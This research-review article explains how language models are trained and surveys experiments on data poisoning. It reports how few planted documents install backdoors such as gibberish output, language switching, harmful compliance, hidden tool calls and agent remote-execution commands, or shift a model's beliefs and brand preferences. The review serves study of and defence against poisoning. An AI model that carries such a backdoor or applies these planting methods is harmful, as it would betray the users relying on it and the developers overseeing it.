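# How few published documents suffice to shift a language model's learned behavior

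## How published text changes a language model

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers train it on existing text, most of which they collect from the public web. Anyone can therefore publish text that a future model may learn from, as the AI company Anthropic notes about its own models. Most people don't publish for this purpose, but some do, such as a firm that wants chatbots to recommend its product, a propaganda office, or an attacker who wants a model to misbehave in response to a chosen trigger. Security researchers call the practice data poisoning when the intent is hostile. The wider term *planted document* covers any document that someone publishes or inserts so that a model will learn from it, whatever the motive.

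The number of planted documents needed to change what a model does depends on how training works and on what kind of change their writer wants. Until 2025, most experiments on this were small, because training a model from scratch takes a great deal of computing.

### Predicting the next token

Training software first cuts text into tokens. A token is a common word, a piece of a rarer word or a punctuation mark, and on average is somewhat shorter than an English word. The model is a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Given a sequence of tokens, it calculates a probability for every token that might come next.

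Suppose a page reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra". If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.1 at that point, its error on the token is −ln(0.1), about 2.3. At a probability of 0.9 the error would be about 0.1. The software works out, for every parameter, whether a slightly higher or a slightly lower value would have made the error smaller, and moves the parameter a little in that direction. In its simplest form the rule is

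θ ← θ − η · ∇L(θ)

where θ stands for all the parameters, L for the average error over a batch of text, ∇L for the direction in which that error rises fastest, and η (the learning rate) for a small number that sets the size of the step.

This rule doesn't check whether the page is correct. If the page had named Sydney, the same calculation would have raised the probability of "Sydney". A trained model gets the answer right largely because most pages on the subject give the right answer.

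The software adjusts the model once per batch, and batches are large. The Allen Institute for AI released the training data and code for Olmo 3, a pair of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that each pretraining batch for the smaller model held 512 stretches of 8,192 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens. At that batch size, training on its 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining text takes roughly 1.4 million adjustments. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) reports 794,728 adjustments, of about 25 million tokens each, for the longest training stage of the model Soofi S.

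A web page of a thousand tokens makes up about one part in 4,200 of an Olmo 3 training batch and one part in 25,000 of a Soofi S batch. Training uses the page only once unless the developers repeat it, and the next batch moves the weights in a different direction. From these figures, one might guess that a few hundred pages would leave no trace.

### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. For Olmo 3, about 76% of the tokens came from some 3.15 billion web pages, 14% from academic papers, 7% from program code, and 0.04% from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. Pretraining produces a *base model*, which continues whatever text it is given. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, as many web pages do.

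Midtraining is a shorter stage on selected documents. Olmo 3's developers used 100 billion tokens, with a large share of mathematics, code and machine-written question-and-answer pairs. Web pages still made up about 27% of the mix. For the 32-billion-parameter model, they ran this stage twice, with the data in a different order each time, and averaged the resulting weights. They then trained the models on a further 50 or 100 billion tokens to handle long documents.

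Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which is next-token training on example conversations. For the version of the 32-billion-parameter model that reasons step by step, this stage used about 2.25 million prompts with answers. Preference training then uses pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning comes last. The model writes its own answers, and software rewards those that pass a check. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training total for the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens.

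| Stage | Main material | Tokens (Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic papers, code | 5.5 trillion |
| Midtraining | Mathematics, code, questions and answers, selected web pages | 100 billion, run twice |
| Long-context extension | Long documents mixed with midtraining data | 100 billion |
| Post-training | Conversations, ranked answers, checkable problems | about 45 billion (whole family) |

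Other developers divide training into phases differently. SmolLM3, another openly documented model, was pretrained on 8 trillion tokens and then trained on another 3.2 trillion, which *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* counts as midtraining. That is over thirty times Olmo 3's midtraining figure. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a midtraining run of up to 500 billion tokens, aimed largely at software work. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the report on a 550-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA, counts the first 20 trillion tokens as pretraining, including a separate phase on higher-quality text that makes up the last 5 trillion.

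Someone who publishes on the open web can reach some training stages more easily than others. Pretraining uses billions of pages without anyone reading them first, while midtraining data is selected more carefully. Most of the answers in the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3's reasoning models came from other language models, so an ordinary web page has little direct way into the data at that stage. An outside contractor who writes fine-tuning examples does have direct access. Each stage also starts from the weights the previous one produced, so a change made in pretraining has to survive every later stage to reach users.

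### Twenty tokens per parameter

A developer with a fixed amount of computing can train a large model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues worked out which balance gives the lowest prediction error, and their result has become a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. Researchers call a model trained this way "Chinchilla-optimal", after a model that Hoffmann's group built. For a model with 13 billion parameters the rule gives 260 billion tokens, which was the largest run in the main experiment on planted documents, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

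Most released models are trained on far more tokens per parameter than the rule specifies, because a small model trained for longer takes less compute to run afterwards. The larger Olmo 3 model had about 170 pretraining tokens per parameter and the smaller one about 850. Soofi S, with roughly 32 billion parameters and 27 trillion tokens, is also near 850. Nemotron 3 Ultra had 36 tokens per parameter, or about 360 when counting only the tenth of its parameters that it uses for any given token.

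Soofi S trained on about a hundred times as much text as the largest model in the Souly experiment but has only two and a half times as many parameters, which works out to about 850 tokens per parameter compared with 20. A finding at the lower ratio may well hold at the higher one, but that still has to be shown.

### Learned or looked up

Published text can affect a chatbot's answers in two ways. If the text is in the training data, it shifts the model's weights, and the model later answers from the weights alone. In *retrieval*, the chatbot's software runs a search when a user asks a question and copies text from a few pages into the model's input. The model then writes its answer using that text, with its weights unchanged.

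A published page can affect a model's answer through retrieval or through training, and the user may see the same sentence in both cases. Retrieval can work within hours of publication, and one page may be enough if the search engine ranks it near the top. The effect ends when the page is taken down or ranked lower. Training takes longer to have an effect. Olmo 3's pretraining data included web pages collected up to the end of December 2024, and the models came out late in 2025. But once text has shifted the weights, deleting the page doesn't change a model that people are already using.

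Dates can sometimes show whether a model learned a claim in training or got it from text it was given while answering. If a model answers from a page published after its training data ends, either it looked the page up or the user pasted it in. Without such a clue, an outsider often can't tell, and a news story about a chatbot repeating a false claim may not establish which happened.

Published text can also affect a model through training and retrieval together. Anthropic gives the example of a model that learned from planted training documents to break down in response to a certain phrase. Someone could then put that phrase on a website, and the model would fail whenever it retrieved the site.

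### Behavior, belief and disposition

Along the training route, a planted document might change any of three things.

A *backdoor* is a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular *trigger*, usually a rare word or phrase. Souly and colleagues trained models to respond to a trigger by producing gibberish, switching from English to German, or complying with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Without the trigger the model should behave normally, so ordinary tests can miss a backdoor because the testers don't know the phrase. The gibberish backdoor is easier to study because researchers can measure it in a base model without post-training the model first.

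A *factual belief* is a claim that the model treats as true whenever the subject comes up, however the user words the question. "Belief" is shorthand for this pattern in the model's answers. Factual beliefs are harder to implant than backdoors, because a model that can recite a false date for a battle may still give the right one when asked about the battle indirectly, and on a well-known subject the planted documents have to compete with all the accurate ones. Researchers usually implant beliefs by *synthetic document finetuning*, which is further training on machine-written documents that take the chosen claim for granted.

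A *disposition* is a general tendency, such as flattering the user or resisting correction, that appears even on subjects the planted documents did not cover. Experiments on dispositions use text about how AI systems behave and test whether the model's own behavior changes.

To study backdoors, researchers have trained models from scratch at several sizes, with an exact number of planted documents in each. Studies of beliefs and dispositions generally use far more documents, often add them after pretraining, and measure success by questioning the model at length. A count from one kind of study therefore can't simply be applied to another. Anthropic also says it is unclear whether its backdoor result, which involved making models produce gibberish, extends to more complex behavior such as writing insecure code.

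### Planted count and planted share

Planted text can be measured as a count or as a share. The *planted count* is the number of planted documents, or of tokens in them, that the model is trained on. It can differ greatly from the number published, because developers discard most of the pages they collect and repeat some of the ones they keep. The *planted share*, which many papers call the poisoning rate, is that count as a fraction of all the training data.

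Earlier work on pretraining mostly assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data. One 2024 paper, which Souly and colleagues cite as typical, set that share at 0.1%. Under the Chinchilla rule, a 600-million-parameter model trains on 12 billion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion, so the attacker would control 12 million tokens in the first case and 260 million in the second. The planted documents in the Souly experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so the attacker would need about 7,000 of them for the smaller model and about 155,000 for the larger one. For the larger Olmo 3 model, which trains on 5.5 trillion tokens, the same share is more than 3 million documents.

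The training stage at which the text appears also matters. A million planted tokens would make up about 0.00002% of that model's pretraining text but 0.001% of one midtraining run, a share about fifty times as large.

The outcome could depend on the planted text's share of the training data or on the absolute amount of planted text. If the share decides, planted text must reach some threshold share s, which is s × D tokens in a training set of D tokens. The amount needed then grows in step with the corpus, and large models are safer than small ones simply because they train on more data. If the absolute amount decides, the threshold is a fixed number of tokens, n, and the share needed, n / D, approaches zero as D grows. A few hundred documents would then be as effective in a corpus of trillions of tokens as in one of billions, and every increase in training data would give an attacker more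 places to put them.

Souly and colleagues tested whether the effect of planted text depends on the number of planted documents or on their share of the training data. They kept the number fixed while increasing the size of the model and the amount of ordinary text. For the gibberish backdoor, 250 documents were enough at every size they tried. More ordinary text might dilute the planted text, but the researchers point out that larger models also learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution.

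## The experiments that found a near-constant number of documents

The 0.1% planted share typical of earlier work comes from *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* by Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), who trained models at five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. Three of their four attacks were backdoors, in which a trigger made the model write gibberish, repeat the private instructions in its input, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth needed no trigger and biased the model toward one product over another, or toward the wrong answer to a factual comparison. For the gibberish backdoor, they also tried smaller shares, each a tenth of the last, and still found a clear effect at 0.001%.

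The experiment couldn't show whether the attacks depended on their share of the training data or on the absolute amount. All five model sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% was always a million tokens, and either rule would have predicted the same results. If the share is what matters, the result is fairly reassuring for anyone building a large model. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which combined many separate experiments in one pretraining run, repeated two of these attacks and again set them by share, at 0.1% and 0.01%.

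### Larger models and fewer examples

The effect of model size was also unclear. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models leaked more of their private instructions, but saw no clear pattern for the other attacks.

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of model size directly, though only in fine-tuning. They took 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each on 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were harmful. One set of harmful examples taught the model to answer dangerous requests, another gave it a hostile slant on Joe Biden, and a third planted a backdoor that made it write code with security holes when the prompt mentioned a particular year. The researchers scored each model's behavior from 0 to 1 before and after fine-tuning and measured the change.

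Larger models generally picked up the bad behavior faster. After five passes through the data, the link between size and learning was statistically significant for the dangerous requests (p = 0.001) and the political slant (p = 0.022), but not for the code backdoor (p = 0.129). In one family, Google's Gemma 2, larger models learned less. Bowen and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn more from each example, but add that safety training may also be easier to remove from a large model.

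Their dataset always held 5,000 examples, so the count and the share again changed together. The results therefore couldn't show whether quicker learning would make up for a larger corpus.

### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the number of planted documents from the effect of their share of the training data. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on its Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, with 100, 250 or 500 planted documents scattered randomly through that text. This gave 12 combinations of model size and document count.

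In those 12 configurations, model size and the amount of training data increase together, so the researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the optimal amount of data. This added 12 configurations, and the training sets then ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers trained each of the 24 configurations three times with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of a training run), for 72 models in all.

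The backdoor was the gibberish one from Zhang and colleagues. To measure it, the researchers used perplexity, which expresses how improbable the tokens of a text are according to a language model:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ )

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token given the ones before it. If every token had a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity would be 20. Perplexity is low for fluent text and very high for a string of random tokens.

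Each model continued 300 passages it had not trained on, once with the trigger added and once without. Souly and colleagues measured the difference in perplexity between the two sets of continuations. They judged that a rise of more than 50 goes with visibly damaged text and counted it as a successful attack.

No model reached that level with 100 planted documents, but models of every size did with 250, and their perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. At an average of 1,680 tokens each, 250 documents come to 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016%, about 22 times less, for the largest. The perplexity figures below are approximate because they are read from the charts that Anthropic published with the study.

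| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 planted documents | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 400 to 500 |

Planted documents made up the largest share of the smallest model's training data, yet its backdoor was the weakest. It was also the last to start producing gibberish, about three quarters of the way through training, while the two largest models started a little after the halfway point. If dilution by ordinary text had decided the outcome, the order should have been reversed. With 500 documents, the results were similar across the four model sizes. All four started producing gibberish between a fifth and a quarter of the way through training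 and finished with a rise of roughly 355 to 460.

Anthropic also plotted the same runs against the number of planted documents each model had been trained on so far. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models began to break down after about 100 to 125 documents, the 2-billion one after 100 to 200, and the smallest after 150 to 250. So the runs with 100 documents probably fell just short, at least for the larger models. The researchers tried only three counts, and 250 was the lowest that worked, so the real minimum for this backdoor could be a good deal lower.

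Across the four sizes, the model changes along with the amount of text, so dilution could be real but hidden by the larger models' quicker learning. The half-size and double-size runs are more informative because the model stays the same while the ordinary text varies fourfold. In both the 600-million and the 2-billion-parameter models, the gibberish set in after about the same number of planted documents, whatever the corpus size. This is good evidence against strong dilution, but only over that fourfold range.

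The experiment also doesn't show whether the number of documents or the number of tokens matters. Souly and colleagues drew all their planted documents from the same range of lengths, so 250 documents always contained about 420,000 tokens.

Zhang and colleagues' older results fit quite well with the idea that a backdoor's success depends on the absolute amount of planted text. Their gibberish backdoor worked clearly at a million planted tokens but not at 100,000, regardless of model size. In the newer experiment, a gibberish backdoor worked at 420,000 tokens and failed at 168,000. The two experiments aren't strictly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues used documents written as chats and tested the models after post-training.

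### From English to German

Gibberish is an easy goal because almost any breakdown of the model's output counts. For a second test, Souly and colleagues chose a backdoor that switches the model from English to German while keeping its text sensible. A backdoor that makes the model comply with dangerous requests would have been closer to what people worry about, but a base model tends to continue harmful text anyway, so the backdoor's effect can't be seen until the model has been trained to refuse.

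The researchers resumed the training of Pythia 6.9B because training from scratch again would have cost too much. Pythia 6.9B is an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and its developers released copies saved at many points during training. The success rate is the percentage of continuations that turn to German after the trigger.

One set of runs started from the halfway point of training, after 71,000 of 143,000 batches, and continued for 300 more. The share of planted examples ranged from 0.1% to 5%. When the share was lower, the model took longer to acquire the backdoor but needed about the same number of planted examples.

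They then varied how they distributed the planted examples across batches. Planted examples made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each batch that contained any, and these batches came at every step, every second step or every fifth step. The spacing hardly mattered, but the model needed more planted examples when they were packed more densely. The researchers hypothesize that the model has to make a certain number of successive adjustments on planted text. A batch produces only one adjustment, even if it contains hundreds of planted examples. Density would make little difference for documents from the open web, since a few hundred of them scattered through a huge corpus will seldom share a batch.

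In a third set of runs, the researchers tested whether it matters how much ordinary text the model has already read. They took copies of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches and trained each only on planted batches, at the same learning rate. All three were reliably switching to German after four batches, though the last had read four times as much ordinary text as the first.

Four Pythia batches hold 4,096 sequences, over sixteen times 250. Some of that excess must come from the dense packing, but the gap is still a reason not to treat 250 as the number for backdoors in general. The experiments show only that the number of documents needed for a given behavior, in a given training setup, stayed nearly constant as the amount of ordinary text changed.

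The backdoor was also fairly well hidden. Without the trigger, the model kept writing English. At first, phrases similar to the trigger sometimes set off the backdoor too. Further ordinary training eliminated these false activations, while the backdoor itself faded more slowly. A model with the backdoor scored within one percentage point of the original on each of eight standard tests of language ability.

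### Fine-tuning on up to 100,000 clean examples

Souly and colleagues repeated the comparison in fine-tuning, where datasets are small enough that their size can be varied widely. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open assistant model from Meta, and GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune through a public service.

The planted examples taught Llama to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. An equal number of harmful requests had no trigger, and the model was meant to refuse them. The rest of the data was ordinary question-and-answer pairs. The researchers ran each combination five times and reported the median. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had very little effect on the number of planted examples needed.

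In the appendix results for GPT-3.5-turbo and the switch to German, success passed 80% at between 50 and 90 planted examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Fifty examples are 5% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% of the largest. The range is imprecise partly because there were few runs, with just one for most settings at 100,000 examples. Teaching GPT-3.5-turbo to comply with harmful requests took more examples than teaching Llama, and the researchers couldn't determine why, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning method.

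They also searched by computer for a simple formula that fitted the results. For GPT-3.5-turbo and the switch to German, it came out as

S = (2/n)^(0.9^k)

where S is the success rate, n the size of the dataset and k the number of planted examples. As k grows, the exponent shrinks toward zero and S approaches 1. Solving for k gives

k = ln[ ln(n/2) / ln(1/S) ] / ln(1/0.9)

so the size of the dataset enters only through the logarithm of a logarithm. For a success rate of 80%, k rises from about 32 at 1,000 examples to about 37 at 100,000. Those values are lower than the measured 50 to 90, perhaps because the published constants are rounded, but the trend doesn't depend on the 0.9. A hundredfold increase in data raises the number needed by about 17%. The matching formula for Pythia contains no n at all. Souly and colleagues caution that many other formulas would fit equally well over the range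 they tested, so this is a poor basis for extrapolating to trillions of tokens.

Other training choices mattered more than the amount of clean data. In the runs with 1,000 examples, lowering the learning rate to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. A count measured at one learning rate may therefore be several times too high or too low for another.

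For Llama, the order of the data also mattered, and planted examples worked best when spread evenly through it. When they all came at the end, 100 were enough but 20 were not, and the number needed was higher after 10,000 clean examples than after 1,000, so clean data did offer some protection in that arrangement. Twenty examples placed at the beginning installed the backdoor, but clean training then wore it away. The researchers have no good explanation for the difference, but they guess that ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights to a point where the planted behavior is harder to learn.

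### Later tests with other behaviors

Souly and colleagues acknowledged that they tested only simple backdoors, in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and did not put the models through realistic post-training. They suggested that more complex behaviors might need more data.

Later work has mostly supported this finding. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) examined a backdoor that makes fine-tuned Llama models open with a word of agreement when they should refuse. About 50 planted examples were enough to create it in models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, with datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. With that many planted examples, the models almost always agreed, but they went on to produce harmful content only 60% to 80% of the time.

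*SilentCall* (2026) found the same pattern, but its backdoor required more than ten times as many planted examples as those in the Llama and GPT-3.5-turbo experiments. The backdoor was a hidden tool call, a request the model sends to another program. The experiment covered 161 training runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, with 25 to 3,181 planted examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones, and counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 planted examples reached that threshold, even when planted examples made up nearly half the data. Success was common from about 1,000 planted examples, but showed no steady trend as their share of the data rose. The count again predicted the outcome better than the share did, though the clean data varied only fourfold.

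The closest follow-up in pretraining is *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes members of both the Zhang and the Souly teams. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, then put them through full post-training as agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command that lets an attacker execute programs on the user's machine. The researchers gave each model 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any attempt produced the command.

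With 250 planted documents, the success rate was 0.0% at every model size. With 2,500, it was at most 0.1% in the two smaller models and 1.4% in the largest. With a planted share of 0.1%, the rate in the largest model reached 92.7% when the trigger was ordinary text and 10.5% when it was a rare string.

Hu and colleagues used much shorter documents than Souly and colleagues, so the zero at 250 documents doesn't directly contradict the earlier result. The shares that Hu and colleagues report imply about 200 tokens per document, so their 250 documents held about 50,000 tokens, an eighth of what Souly and colleagues used. Their 2,500 documents, at about 500,000 tokens, are a fairer comparison. With slightly less text than that, Souly and colleagues reliably made a 13-billion-parameter model produce gibberish. The 2,500 documents got an agent to run the harmful command on only 1.4% of prompts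 in 32 attempts, and in 0.07% of single attempts. Running the command is a harder behavior to teach, and Hu and colleagues measured it after post-training instead of before. The experiment doesn't show how much each of these differences contributed to the lower rate.

The experiments by Hu and colleagues don't settle whether this backdoor depends on the number of documents with the trigger or on their share of the corpus. They put 50,000 documents with the rare trigger into three corpora, each matched to the size of its model, and got success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest. Each figure comes from a single run. Training the middle-sized model on a larger corpus with about ten times as many of these documents gave success rates from 0.3% to 9.4%, depending on the random seed. Because results vary this much between seeds, single runs can't establish a rule.

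Model size had a more consistent effect. When all three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same planted text and an ordinary-text trigger, average success rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. This agrees with Bowen and colleagues' fine-tuning results. On this evidence, larger models are at least no harder to corrupt with a fixed amount of text in a fixed corpus.

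Some effects of planted text lack the sharp threshold seen with the gibberish backdoor. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes a base model of 65 million parameters that learned to favor one of two named entities. Its preference shifted by 3.0 percentage points at a planted share of 0.001%, 9.5 at 0.01% and 18.6 at 0.1%. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured the general loss of quality on ordinary text and found that it follows a power law in the planted share, Δ ≈ C·εᵃ, where Δ is the relative rise in perplexity and ε is the share. Neither result contradicts a constant count for backdoors, because neither experiment held the number of planted documents fixed while enlarging the corpus.

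There is little evidence for models above 13 billion parameters, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the gibberish experiment at that size as of December 2026. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested several kinds of backdoor in models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and found no consistent relation between model size and how well they worked. A backdoor that makes the model misclassify text worked in nearly every case at 1 and 4 billion parameters and strongly at 70 billion, but barely worked in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Another, which changes the sentiment of the model's answers, worked at 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters but failed completely at 7 and 70 billion.

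## Why the number matters more than the share, and when it may not

The largest training set in the Souly experiment held 260 billion tokens, and developers now train on up to a hundred times that. Whether 250 documents would still be enough depends on why the number needed stayed nearly constant. Perhaps no other text competes with a rare trigger. Perhaps a model needs a certain number of adjustments to learn anything, however much other text it trains on in between. Or larger models may learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution. Each explanation could be partly right, but they lead to different predictions for larger training sets and for subjects that many other people have written about.

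### Text that competes with the planted text

Suppose that in some context n planted documents continue with one answer and c other documents continue with a different one. If the model gives the planted answer a probability p, its total error on these documents is

−n · ln(p) − c · ln(1 − p)

which is smallest at

p = n / (n + c)

A model that fitted its training data perfectly would give the planted answer a probability equal to its share of the text on that point, regardless of how much other text the corpus contained. This is only an illustration, since a real model uses the same parameters for many contexts and never fits its data perfectly.

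With 250 planted documents, the weight is 1 when no other document covers the same point, 0.5 when 250 others do, and about 0.0025 when 100,000 do. A rare trigger appears only in the planted documents, so adding billions of other pages leaves the weight at 1.

On a well-covered subject, c grows with the corpus. If one page in a million contradicts the planted claim, a corpus of 3 billion pages contains 3,000 competing pages, and a corpus of 30 billion contains 30,000. The writer would need ten times as many planted documents in the larger corpus to give the claim the same weight. The formula predicts that the count rule will fail on such subjects and that the outcome will depend on the planted share of the text on the subject.

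Even for triggers, the formula is incomplete. When Souly and colleagues continued training a backdoored model on clean text, the backdoor slowly faded, although nothing in that text contradicted it. Hu and colleagues also had much more success with a trigger made of ordinary text than with a rare string, although the rare string should have worked better if only competition mattered. The lack of competing text probably explains why ordinary pages do so little to dilute a backdoor, but not why the model needs hundreds of planted documents, since by the formula one would be enough.

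### Many small adjustments

One document isn't enough because each adjustment is small. The adjustment toward a planted token is proportional to the learning rate and to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model currently assigns to that token. The model has to train on the text repeatedly before p gets close to 1. This would explain the successive adjustments that Souly and colleagues think a model needs.

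Chang and colleagues described a similar process for facts in 2024. They inserted passages about invented facts into the pretraining of an existing model. The probability of each fact rose a little with every exposure, then fell partway back as training continued on other text. If planted documents work the same way, the spacing between them should matter.

The pretraining results are rather surprising if models forget between exposures. The smallest model's training data had 250 poisoned documents in 12 billion tokens, or one every 48 million tokens on average. The largest model's data had one about every billion tokens, and that model learned the backdoor at least as well. In the 5.5 trillion tokens used to train the larger Olmo 3 model, 250 documents would be 22 billion tokens apart on average. Forgetting could make 250 documents too few if they were far enough apart, but the experiments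 don't indicate at what distance.

The size of the adjustments to a model's weights has not had a consistent effect across studies. In fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, lowering the learning rate greatly increased the number of examples needed. *LMEnt* (2025), which tracked how models acquire facts during pretraining, found no correlation between the facts learned at each stage and the learning rate, which fell as training went on.

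*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, a review, reports that poisoning an image-recognition network takes roughly 200 to 400 planted samples, whether the network trains on 10,000 images or a million. It attributes this to repetition, since developers commonly go through a dataset three to five times, which turns 250 samples into 750 to 1,250 exposures. Repetition can't explain the results of the Souly pretraining runs, where each planted document appeared only once.

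### Larger models learn more from each example

Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with twice as many parameters trains on twice as much text. If the extra text halved the effect of each planted document and the extra parameters doubled it, the number of planted documents needed would stay the same. There is good evidence that extra parameters increase the effect. Bowen and colleagues saw this in fine-tuning, and Hu and colleagues saw it in pretraining. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), a study of how factual recall depends on model size and topic frequency, cites earlier work showing that larger models memorize more of their training data.

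The two effects would cancel exactly only by coincidence, though, and the Souly runs at a fixed model size are also evidence against this as the main explanation.

The difference between these explanations matters in practice for small models with long training runs. The smaller Olmo 3 model has 7 billion parameters, like one of the models in the Souly experiment, but it trained on 42 times as much text. If a trigger works because nothing competes with it, a few hundred documents might well be enough for this model too. If the count stays constant only because larger models make up for dilution, the same documents could fail, because this model trained on far more text without having any extra parameters.

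### When other text disagrees

The formula is easiest to check when a researcher controls both n and c. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models of 3.5 million to 3.08 billion parameters on math problems with both correct and incorrect solutions. Krestnikov then calculated how each model divided its probability between the correct solution and every incorrect one the setup could have produced.

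When the two kinds of solution were equally common and the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution got between 49.3% and 50.7% of the probability in models of 418 million parameters and up. This is almost exactly the half that n/(n+c) predicts, so the models didn't favor the truth. When the errors followed no pattern, the correct solution got somewhat more, 54.5% to 56.8%. In a smaller model with four random errors for every correct solution, the correct one got 36.1%, although it made up only 20% of the solutions.

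A writer who makes the same false claim in every document resembles the consistent rule, while people who each get the subject wrong in their own way are more like the random errors, and their mistakes have less effect. In one exception to this pattern, a consistent rule that falsified only the first multiplication in a problem left the correct solution with 55.6% in the 86-million-parameter model. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

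Krestnikov also varied the proportions for the consistent rule. When false solutions made up 60% of the text, the models rated the false solution as more likely than the correct one in 72% of pairs, and at 80% this rose to 90% of pairs. These figures measure how often the false solution ranked first, so one can't compare them directly with the probability shares above. A model that matched the frequencies exactly on every problem would have ranked the more common answer first every time. Rankings matter in practice because a chatbot usually gives one answer, and it will seldom give a claim that has a probability of only a few percent.

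The result for consistent errors also held for text from Wikipedia. Krestnikov replaced each name with the same substitute throughout a set of paragraphs and trained models on an equal mix of true and altered text. The models assigned the true paragraph a higher probability in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, close to chance.

These experiments support the formula when the two sides are fairly evenly matched. They don't show what happens when one side has 250 documents and the other has 100,000. *Predictable Confabulations* cites a relevant finding, called knowledge overshadowing: facts that appear often in training can keep a model from recalling related facts that appear rarely.

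### Preferences between well-known brands

The web contains a great deal of text about Boeing and Airbus, so by the formula a small number of planted documents should have little effect on how a model compares them, and less as the corpus grows. For *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues trained models of five sizes on about 40 tokens per parameter and planted short texts that favored Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They then compared the probability a model gave to a text favoring the promoted brand with the probability it gave to the same text with the names swapped. Models trained without planted texts favored the promoted brand 52% to 55% of the time.

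Graf and colleagues arranged their results by planted share. The table below sorts them by the number of planted tokens, which we calculated by multiplying the share by 40 and by the number of parameters.

| Planted tokens (own calculation) | Planted share | Parameters | Shift toward the promoted brand, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 0.001% | 65 million | 3.0 |
| 60,000 | 0.001% | 150 million | 4.7 |
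| 104,000 | 0.001% | 260 million | 6.5 |
| 260,000 | 0.01% | 65 million | 9.5 |
| 284,000 | 0.001% | 709 million | 11.1 |
| 520,000 | 0.001% | 1.3 billion | 11.2 |
| 600,000 | 0.01% | 150 million | 16.0 |
| 1.04 million | 0.01% | 260 million | 15.1 |
| 2.6 million | 0.1% | 65 million | 18.6 |
| 2.84 million | 0.01% | 709 million | 17.6 |
| 5.2 million | 0.01% | 1.3 billion | 18.7 |
| 6.0 million | 0.1% | 150 million | 20.1 |
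| 10.4 million | 0.1% | 260 million | 19.6 |
| 28.4 million | 0.1% | 709 million | 20.7 |
| 52 million | 0.1% | 1.3 billion | 19.0 |

As the number of tokens increases, the shift rises almost steadily until about 2.6 million tokens and then levels off at around 18 to 21 points. The share predicts the shift less well. At a share of 0.001%, the shift ranges from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest.

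The most informative comparison is between 260,000 planted tokens in the 65-million-parameter model and 284,000 in the 709-million-parameter one. The shifts were 9.5 and 11.1 points, although the planted share was ten times smaller in the larger model. Planting 2.6 and 2.84 million tokens also produced similar shifts, of 18.6 and 17.6 points, but the effect had leveled off by then, so almost any two amounts that large would have given similar results. However, the 150-million-parameter model shifted by 16.0 points with 600,000 planted tokens, while the 1.3-billion-parameter one shifted by only 11.2 with 520,000. The effect fell by 30% for a 13% drop in planted tokens, so dilution by other training text may have weakened it somewhat.

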